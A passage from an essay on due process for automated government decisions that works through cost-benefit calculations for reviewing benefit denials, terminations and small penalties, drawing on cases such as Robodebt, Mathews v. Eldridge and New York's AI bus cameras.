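Lawsuits are still a poor substitute for finding the fault earlier. Ho and colleagues point out that general courts may know little about running a benefits program or designing a test of one. A lawsuit also can't begin until enough people have been harmed and a lawyer has heard about it.

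### Quality control inside the agency

Mashaw proposed a different remedy in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). He argued that an agency deciding many claims owes people a well-managed process as well as a hearing. In his proposal, supervisors would regularly sample decisions, whether or not anyone had appealed, check whether they were accurate, fair and prompt, and trace mistakes to the instructions or training that caused them. This approach, known as managerial due process, protects people who would never appeal and can prevent further mistakes by correcting their causes.

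Quality control would have caught some of the faults in Michigan, where reviewing a sample of the fraud accusations would have shown that most were wrong. It could have missed Robodebt if reviewers had checked only whether staff followed the department's instructions, because nearly every debt calculated by averaging income could have passed that check. Reviewers find departures from a rule more easily than flaws in the rule itself, so they need to work from the statute and be free to say that the instructions conflict with it.

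*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Ho and David Marcus, shows that even a program with sensible methods can achieve little. The paper evaluates a program at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides federal appeals over disability and other benefits. Staff attorneys checked a random sample of judges' decisions before the board sent them out, so that judges could correct any errors.

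The board randomly chose which decisions its attorneys checked, so those decisions should otherwise have resembled the rest. If the checks improved them, veterans should have appealed them less often to the federal court that reviews the board, and the court should have found fault with them less often. Ames and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either. The usual distortions in reversal rates would have affected checked and unchecked decisions alike.

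They put much of the blame on how the board used the results. It reported the share of decisions without errors as a measure of its own accuracy, so it had a reason to count few things as errors. The attorneys could then pass decisions that the court would later send back. An agency that wants to learn from its samples should not let the people being evaluated decide what counts as a mistake, and it should compare the results with what independent reviewers find.

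### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues go further than Mashaw and argue that the Constitution already requires agencies to test software that significantly affects benefits. An agency that has never measured its software's error rate can't give a court the error figures that the Mathews test calls for. In their view, adopting the software anyway probably violates due process, because it exposes people to a risk of unknown size. No court has accepted the argument in this general form, but a judge could already apply part of it by asking the agency for its error rate and giving less weight to its assurances if it doesn't have one.

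Their best evidence that agencies can do this comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 1978, congressional auditors began checking the IRS telephone help line and found that its staff answered about 87 percent of questions correctly. The IRS objected to the auditors' methods in later rounds, then built its own system of test calls in 1988. It reported 90.4 percent accuracy in 2023, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the auditors improved their questions over the years.

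In 1989 the IRS tested software that guided employees through the questions they should ask a caller, and early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. Auditors noticed that nobody had checked whether employees used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused to pay for more of it until the IRS tested it further.

One objection to requiring tests of software is that agencies seldom test the human process it would replace. Most state unemployment offices don't measure how often their call centers give correct answers. If only software has to pass a test, an agency may keep a bad human process because that is easier, leaving its clients worse off.

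Ho and colleagues answer that the amount of testing should depend on the risk. Software that turns scanned forms into text may need only an accuracy score and occasional spot checks, while software that decides claims should undergo field experiments and continuing review. They would let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation if participants have a reliable fallback. An agency that has never measured its staff's accuracy could do so while introducing the software, rather than delaying it to establish a baseline. They also want most testing to happen after adoption, because real claimants ask questions that no laboratory test includes.

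This answers the objection well for chatbots and document tools. It is less reassuring for software that can stop someone's income, because testing it after adoption exposes the first claimants to its mistakes. For those systems, an agency could run the software alongside its staff for a few months without acting on the output, and measure both against a careful review of the same cases. That would provide the missing human baseline before anyone lost a benefit because of the software.

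Testing also helps only if somebody acts on the result. In 2017, the Department of Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to examine Robodebt. The royal commission concluded that the department's head decided not to have the nearly finished report delivered, because its account of the scheme's deficiencies was damaging. An evaluation is a weak safeguard if the agency that commissions it can also withhold it. The commission recommended that the government publish its rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving an outside body the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government says it accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

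### What appeals find that tests miss

Ho and colleagues write that individual appeals probably do little for the accuracy of the whole system. The way the Australian department handled appeal results supports them. But tribunal members were right about averaging in most of the decisions that addressed it, years before the government gave in. The department needed a duty to respond to those rulings more than it needed another study.

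Appeals also find faults that nobody thought to look for. A tester checks a formula for the mistakes she can imagine, and she may not think to ask how long it takes to move a person from bed to wheelchair unless she has cared for someone with a spinal injury. Pell knows because it happens every morning. Landau and colleagues describe such challenges as a way to discover systemic errors, and advise agencies to track how many people object and what they object to. If 30 people complain about transfers in one month, the agency knows to test how the formula handles transfers.

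In the Netherlands, lawyers' work for individual parents led to press coverage and questions in parliament, which led to a compensation plan. If people had not kept objecting, the officials who thought the system was working would have had little reason to investigate it.

The other argument for appeals applies whether or not they reveal faults. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui note in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that some scholars value the ability to contest decisions for its own sake, though most defend it as a means to justice or autonomy. They add that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, rather than the person having to show that it was unfair. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove debts that the department had never established.

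An audit can show that a formula is wrong for 500 people and get them all refunds, but it doesn't explain to any of them why an official thought they had lied. A Dutch mother whom the tax administration had labeled a fraudster might reasonably want the money, the label removed and an explanation from someone who had read her file. Carney asked the Australian department for an explanation in one person's case, but the department did not attend the hearing. The new tribunal can order it to attend.

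## How does the balance come out for particular decisions?

Australia's new tribunal can make a government department attend a hearing about a debt of A$2,000. Motorists in Chicago once sought something similar, arguing that due process required the police officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing and answer questions. Richard Posner (1997), a federal appeals judge, rejected the argument in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* by putting numbers into the Mathews test.

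The city issued 4 million tickets a year. Motorists challenged 5 percent of them, and about 67,000 of the challenges led to a hearing. Posner supposed that requiring officers to attend would double the number of hearings requested, because motorists would hope the officer didn't show up. If officers came to half of those hearings and spent two hours on each, the city would lose 134,000 police hours a year, or one hour per hearing requested. He also supposed that an officer's presence would lower the chance of a wrong finding from 5 to 2.5 percent. With an average fine of $55, that would save about $1.38 per hearing.

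Posner called these calculations "inexact, to say the least," but his conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. If mistakes had been ten times as common, an hour of police time would still have saved less than $14.

### Putting the test into numbers

In an earlier case about towing, *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, Posner (1982) described the benefit of a safeguard as the value of what a person stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the government will wrongly take it. He thought judges could rarely measure either quantity, but writing down the relationship might help them think.

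To apply this to reviewing a denial, let *e* be the chance that the denial is wrong, *c* the chance that the review catches the mistake, *L* the loss it would then avoid, and *k* the cost of the review, including the person's own time. Review is worth its cost when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

The break-even error rate is *k*/(*cL*). If a review costs $100 and catches half of all mistakes, and each mistake costs someone $2,000, the review pays for itself when more than 10 percent of the denials reviewed are wrong. The error rate *e* is the rate among the denials the agency reviews, which is probably lower if it reviews every denial than if it reviews only those that people appeal.

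Reviewers can also reverse correct denials. If they reverse a share *f* of them, at a cost of *G* each, review is worthwhile when *ecL* > *k* + (1 − *e*)*fG*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, derives a similar rule using the errors that remain after a human check. Under its rule, review isn't worthwhile at any error rate if the reviewers are careless or expensive enough.

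### A refused stay in a nursing facility

Suppose a doctor's review of a refused nursing facility stay costs $500 and catches every mistake. For the loss from each mistake, we can use $16,000, the average Medicare payment for such a stay in KFF's figures. The break-even error rate is then 3.125 percent. At a 4 percent error rate, reviewing 100 denials costs $50,000 and corrects four mistakes, which is worth $64,000.

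In HHS OIG's data, insurers reversed about 17 percent of all nursing facility denials on appeal. That is more than five times the break-even rate of 3 percent, but those patients already got a review. The case for reviewing every denial depends on whether more than 3 percent of the remaining denials were wrong, and nobody has measured that. OIG's older random sample, which covered all kinds of treatment, offers a rough guide. Thirteen percent of denials were wrong and insurers reversed less than 6 percent, so at least 7 of every 100 denials were probably wrong and not reversed.

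If 7 percent is about right for nursing facilities too, reviewing every denial is worthwhile when the average loss is more than about $7,100. The $16,000 is the price of the care, which may differ greatly from the harm of going without it. A patient who goes home and breaks a hip loses far more, while one whose daughter can look after her may lose less.

Wrongful reversals weaken the case for review. If the doctor also approves 5 percent of the stays that the insurer was right to refuse, at $16,000 each, the break-even rate rises to 7.7 percent. A cheaper first look would lower it. Suppose a nurse spends $50 worth of time on each file and sends the most doubtful third to the doctor, and together they catch four out of five wrongful refusals. The break-even rate is then 3.7 percent, even with the same rate of wrongful reversals among the files the doctor sees.

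An insurer or agency with too few doctors to review every file has to choose which ones they read. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that the best policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, largest first. A 5 percent chance of correcting a wrongful refusal of a $43,000 long-term hospital stay is worth $2,150, while a 10 percent chance for a nursing facility stay is worth $1,600, so the doctor should read the hospital file first. The proof assumes that the estimated chances of error are accurate. A formula that makes the same error in many cases may produce confident estimates in those cases, so the doctors should also read some files at random.

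### Ending a subsistence benefit

When an agency stops a family's only income, how long the family waits matters most. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court let Eldridge sue before he had finished the agency's appeals process, partly because back pay might not repair the damage of wrongly ending his disability benefits.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. An agency ends the benefits of 100 families, who each get $900 a month, and 20 of the terminations are wrong. Families who win get back pay, but the wait does other damage, such as late fees and missed meals. This averages $1,000 per family for a one-month wait and $12,000 for three months, because by then some families have lost their homes. Each hearing costs $500. All 20 wrongly terminated families appeal. So do 20 of the other families if payments stop at once, or 60 if payments continue until the decision. The total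 cost of the damage, the hearings and the payments to ineligible families is:

| | Decision in three months | Decision in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payments at once | $260,000 | $40,000 |
| Keep paying until the decision | $202,000 | $94,000 |

Faster decisions save at least $108,000 whichever policy the agency chooses. When decisions take three months, the agency should keep paying if at least 16 of the 100 terminations are wrong. When they take one month, stopping payments at once is cheaper.

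But an agency may promise a decision in one month and take three, much as New York's officials missed their deadlines before *Goldberg*. Continuing payments is cheaper once about half of the decisions are that late. The table also counts every dollar paid to an ineligible family as a loss, although the money still feeds someone. If we count only half of each dollar as a loss, continuing payments is cheaper once a sixth of the decisions take three months.

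Continued payment also gives the agency a reason to hurry, because each month of delay costs it $54,000. If payments stop at once, the families bear nearly all the cost of a late decision. An agency should therefore have to show that it meets its deadlines before it may stop a subsistence benefit ahead of the hearing.

For most other sums of money, waiting does less damage. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court's ruling that a man who paid to recover his towed car was entitled to a hearing within five days. If the city was wrong, a refund with interest would make up for most of what he lost.

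### A $60 penalty

If we assume that reviewing a $60 penalty costs $40 and catches every mistake, review pays for itself only when more than two-thirds of the reviewed penalties are wrong, and few systems make mistakes that often.

The independent Traffic Penalty Tribunal decides appeals against parking, bus lane and similar penalties in England and Wales, outside London. According to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), it decided 21,514 appeals that year and allowed 7,152, or a third. PATROL, the committee of local councils that funds the tribunal, spent about £3.04 million, according to its *July 2026 JC Agenda* (2026). That is about £109 for each of the tribunal's 27,825 cases, though some of the money paid for PATROL's other work. At anything near that price, refunds alone could not cover the cost of reviewing a $60 penalty.

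The tribunal may still be worth having. Councils chose not to contest 4,831 of the appeals it allowed, sometimes because the motorist had sent new evidence, such as proof of having sold the car. Adjudicators decided four times as many cases on paper as at hearings, which they held by phone or video. The cost per penalty is also small. Parking Review's *PATROL cuts costs to member councils* (2018) reports that councils paid 30 pence for each penalty they issued in 2018. Motorists who never appeal may benefit too, if the possibility of review makes councils more careful. Posner pointed out that fines would give people no reason to park legally if a city issued them at random.

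Small penalties can also grow. IRRPP's *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, a study of Chicago, found that people contested only 7 percent of wrongly issued tickets and that as many as 22 percent incurred late penalties. In New York, fines for blocking a bus lane or bus stop start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat violators, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin July 18 on Two Manhattan Bus Routes* (2025). Appeals must also be cheap for the motorist. In Chicago, motorists who lost their case had to pay a $200 filing fee, twice the maximum fine, to go to court, a remedy Posner called "illusory."

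The break-even rates for nursing facilities and penalties change as follows if one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Nursing facility denial | $60 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3% | 67% |
| Review catches half of the mistakes | 6% | Never pays |
| Loss is a quarter as large | 12.5% | Never pays |
| Loss grows to $250 | – | 16% |
| Review costs four times as much | 12.5% | Never pays |
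| Review costs an eighth as much | 0.4% | 8% |

For nursing facilities, every rate in the table is below the 13 percent of denials that were wrong in the older sample. But two are above the 7 percent that probably stayed wrong, and several unfavorable changes at once would reverse the conclusion. Medicare should therefore sample the unappealed denials before it pays for a full review of each one. For penalties, a full hearing is hard to justify under any of these assumptions, but a $5 check, in which an official looks at the photograph for a few minutes, is much easier.

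Software can help make reviews that cheap. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food assistance cases in which AI flags possible errors for checking. Reaching the target error rate without the flags typically cost 4.2 times as much as with them when each flag took ten minutes to check, and 8 times as much when it took two and a half. The ratio fell to 2.5 when ordinary checks found 90 percent of the errors instead of 50 percent. The simulation covered payment errors, so the savings might differ for denials, where the missing evidence is often outside the file.

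### When one test beats thousands of appeals

New York's buses carry cameras that use AI to detect illegally parked cars. Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, reports that a programming error produced about 800 wrong tickets, and that the city sent about 3,000 more during what should have been a 60-day warning period. George Han, who had parked legally, got about a dozen. He fought them in court with little success, then told his story to a local television station and received a flurry of apologies. The transit authority said it was canceling the wrong tickets and refunding the fines.

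City employees were supposed to watch the video of each violation before issuing a ticket, but they missed hundreds of these mistakes. If New Yorkers contested wrong tickets as rarely as people in Chicago do, they would challenge about 270 of the 3,800. If they contested all 3,800, the reviews would cost $152,000 at $40 each and would not change the cameras.

To compare appeals with a test of the whole system, suppose a fault affects *N* people. A test and repair cost *F* in total and have a chance *s* of correcting the fault for everyone. Without the test, a share *a* of those people appeal, and each appeal has a net benefit of *cL* − *k*. The test is the better choice when

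*N* > *F*/[*sL* − *a*(*cL* − *k*)].

This comparison assumes that testing for a fault and repairing it costs $100,000 in total and has a 50 percent chance of success. If the penalty is $60, 7 percent of people appeal, and $40 reviews catch every mistake, testing is better than relying on individual reviews when the fault affects more than about 3,500 people. New York's 3,800 tickets would have been just above that threshold. For Pell's formula, a year of lost care is worth $13,520. If 10 percent of people appeal, and a $500 review has only a 20 percent chance of success because most reviewers rerun the formula, testing is better when the fault affects at least 16 people.

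If the test has only a 10 percent chance of success, the numbers rise to about 21,700 people for penalties and 89 for home care. They rise tenfold again if the agency has no complaints and thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a fault exists. Testing is therefore worthwhile for home care in any program of ordinary size, even on pessimistic assumptions. For small penalties, it depends on how many the city issues and how cheaply it can test. A city could test for much less than $100,000 by parking a few cars legally along a bus route and seeing whether they get tickets.

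### Prices, convenient numbers and a minimum

An agency can use a break-even rate even when nobody can say exactly what a loss, such as a month of missed baths, is worth. For nursing facility denials, it needs to decide only whether the average loss is more than about $7,100. An agency that refuses to do the calculation still implicitly puts a value on the loss. If one denial in ten is wrong and the agency won't spend $500 on a review that would catch the mistake, it is treating the loss as less than $5,000.

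Estimating *L* from what people would pay is misleading, because a poor family can't offer as much as a rich one to keep its home. The estimate should come from what happens to people after a wrongful denial, such as evictions and hospital admissions.

Agencies may also choose numbers that favor the result they want. An insurer that wanted fewer reviews could include its office rent in the cost and count only part of the patient's loss. With *k* at $2,000 and *L* at $3,000, the break-even rate for nursing facility denials would be 67 percent instead of 3 percent.

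The paper on financial documents proposes rules that would make this harder. An organization would set its values through a documented process, choose its maximum error rate before testing, and not relax its standards after seeing the errors. It would also have to show that the highest error rate consistent with its sample is acceptable, so little data would count against it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate for nursing facilities, an insurer would have to check 95 randomly chosen denials and find no mistakes. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 2,995 error-free denials. Both numbers assume that mistakes are independent, so they are too low for a system with shared errors.

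If an agency has never measured its error rate, a court could assume the highest rate the evidence allows until it does.

The last objection is that people are owed some procedure whatever the calculation shows. Mashaw's argument from dignity supports this, and so does an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked them to choose between imaginary hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. People were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if they could have a human review a rejection. This effect did not grow as the error rate rose, although it should have if people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes.

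The experiment is suggestive at best, because participants didn't learn how often a second look succeeded and may not have multiplied probabilities as the formula does. But an independent bias audit made them only about 7 percentage points more likely to choose a system, so an agency shouldn't expect people to accept testing in place of a chance to respond.

Powell also recognized a minimum, writing that the Court had consistently required "some form of hearing" before a person finally loses property.

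A right to be heard helps only people who can use it. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) argues that American states already give tenants and debtors many formal chances to be heard, but that millions of people without lawyers can't make real use of them. It calls for judges to ask for the relevant facts and for courts to monitor their own systems for errors. It draws on *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a father jailed for not paying child support had no right to an appointed lawyer, but that the state needed other safeguards, such as asking whether he could afford to pay.

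A reasonable minimum for automated decisions is to give people a reason and the main facts behind it, ask them what might be missing, and require someone who can change the result to read their answer. For a $60 penalty, this might cost $5. If 10 percent of the penalties that people question are wrong, the expected saving is $6, so the minimum can be worthwhile even without counting its value to people who lose their challenges.

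### A ladder of procedures

These results suggest four levels of individual procedure, each of which includes the safeguards of the levels above it in the table unless it replaces them with stronger ones:

| What the person could lose | Example | How they can challenge it | While they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small sum | A $60 penalty | Evidence with the notice, a free online reply and a review on paper | No late fees |
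| A larger sum that back pay can replace | A benefit refused to someone with savings | Fresh review by a different official within two weeks, with a phone call on request | Interest on late payments |
| Essential income or care | Pell's care hours or Pratt's benefit | A hearing within a month, before someone who can set the formula aside | Payments or care continue, and applicants with good evidence get provisional payments |
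| Health or safety within days | A refused nursing facility stay | A second person checks the denial before it goes out, and an outside doctor can review it within three days | The patient stays in the hospital at no extra charge |

The time limits are judgments, and an agency should shorten them if its records show that harm comes sooner. The value of testing depends on the total loss across everyone affected, so the amount of testing doesn't follow the same levels. A city that issues a million $60 penalties should test its cameras thoroughly, even though each motorist gets only a review on paper. Every level needs random checks of decisions that nobody challenged.

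These levels depend on what a particular person could lose, whereas Canada's impact levels apply to a whole system. A driver with a dozen tickets may owe more than a month's rent. The form for contesting a penalty could include the question, "Could you lose your home, your job or medical care because of this penalty?" Anyone who answered yes would get a quick hearing. Some people would answer yes falsely, but if each hearing costs $500 and one of them prevents a $12,000 loss for a family, the question is worth including even if 20 other hearings were unnecessary.
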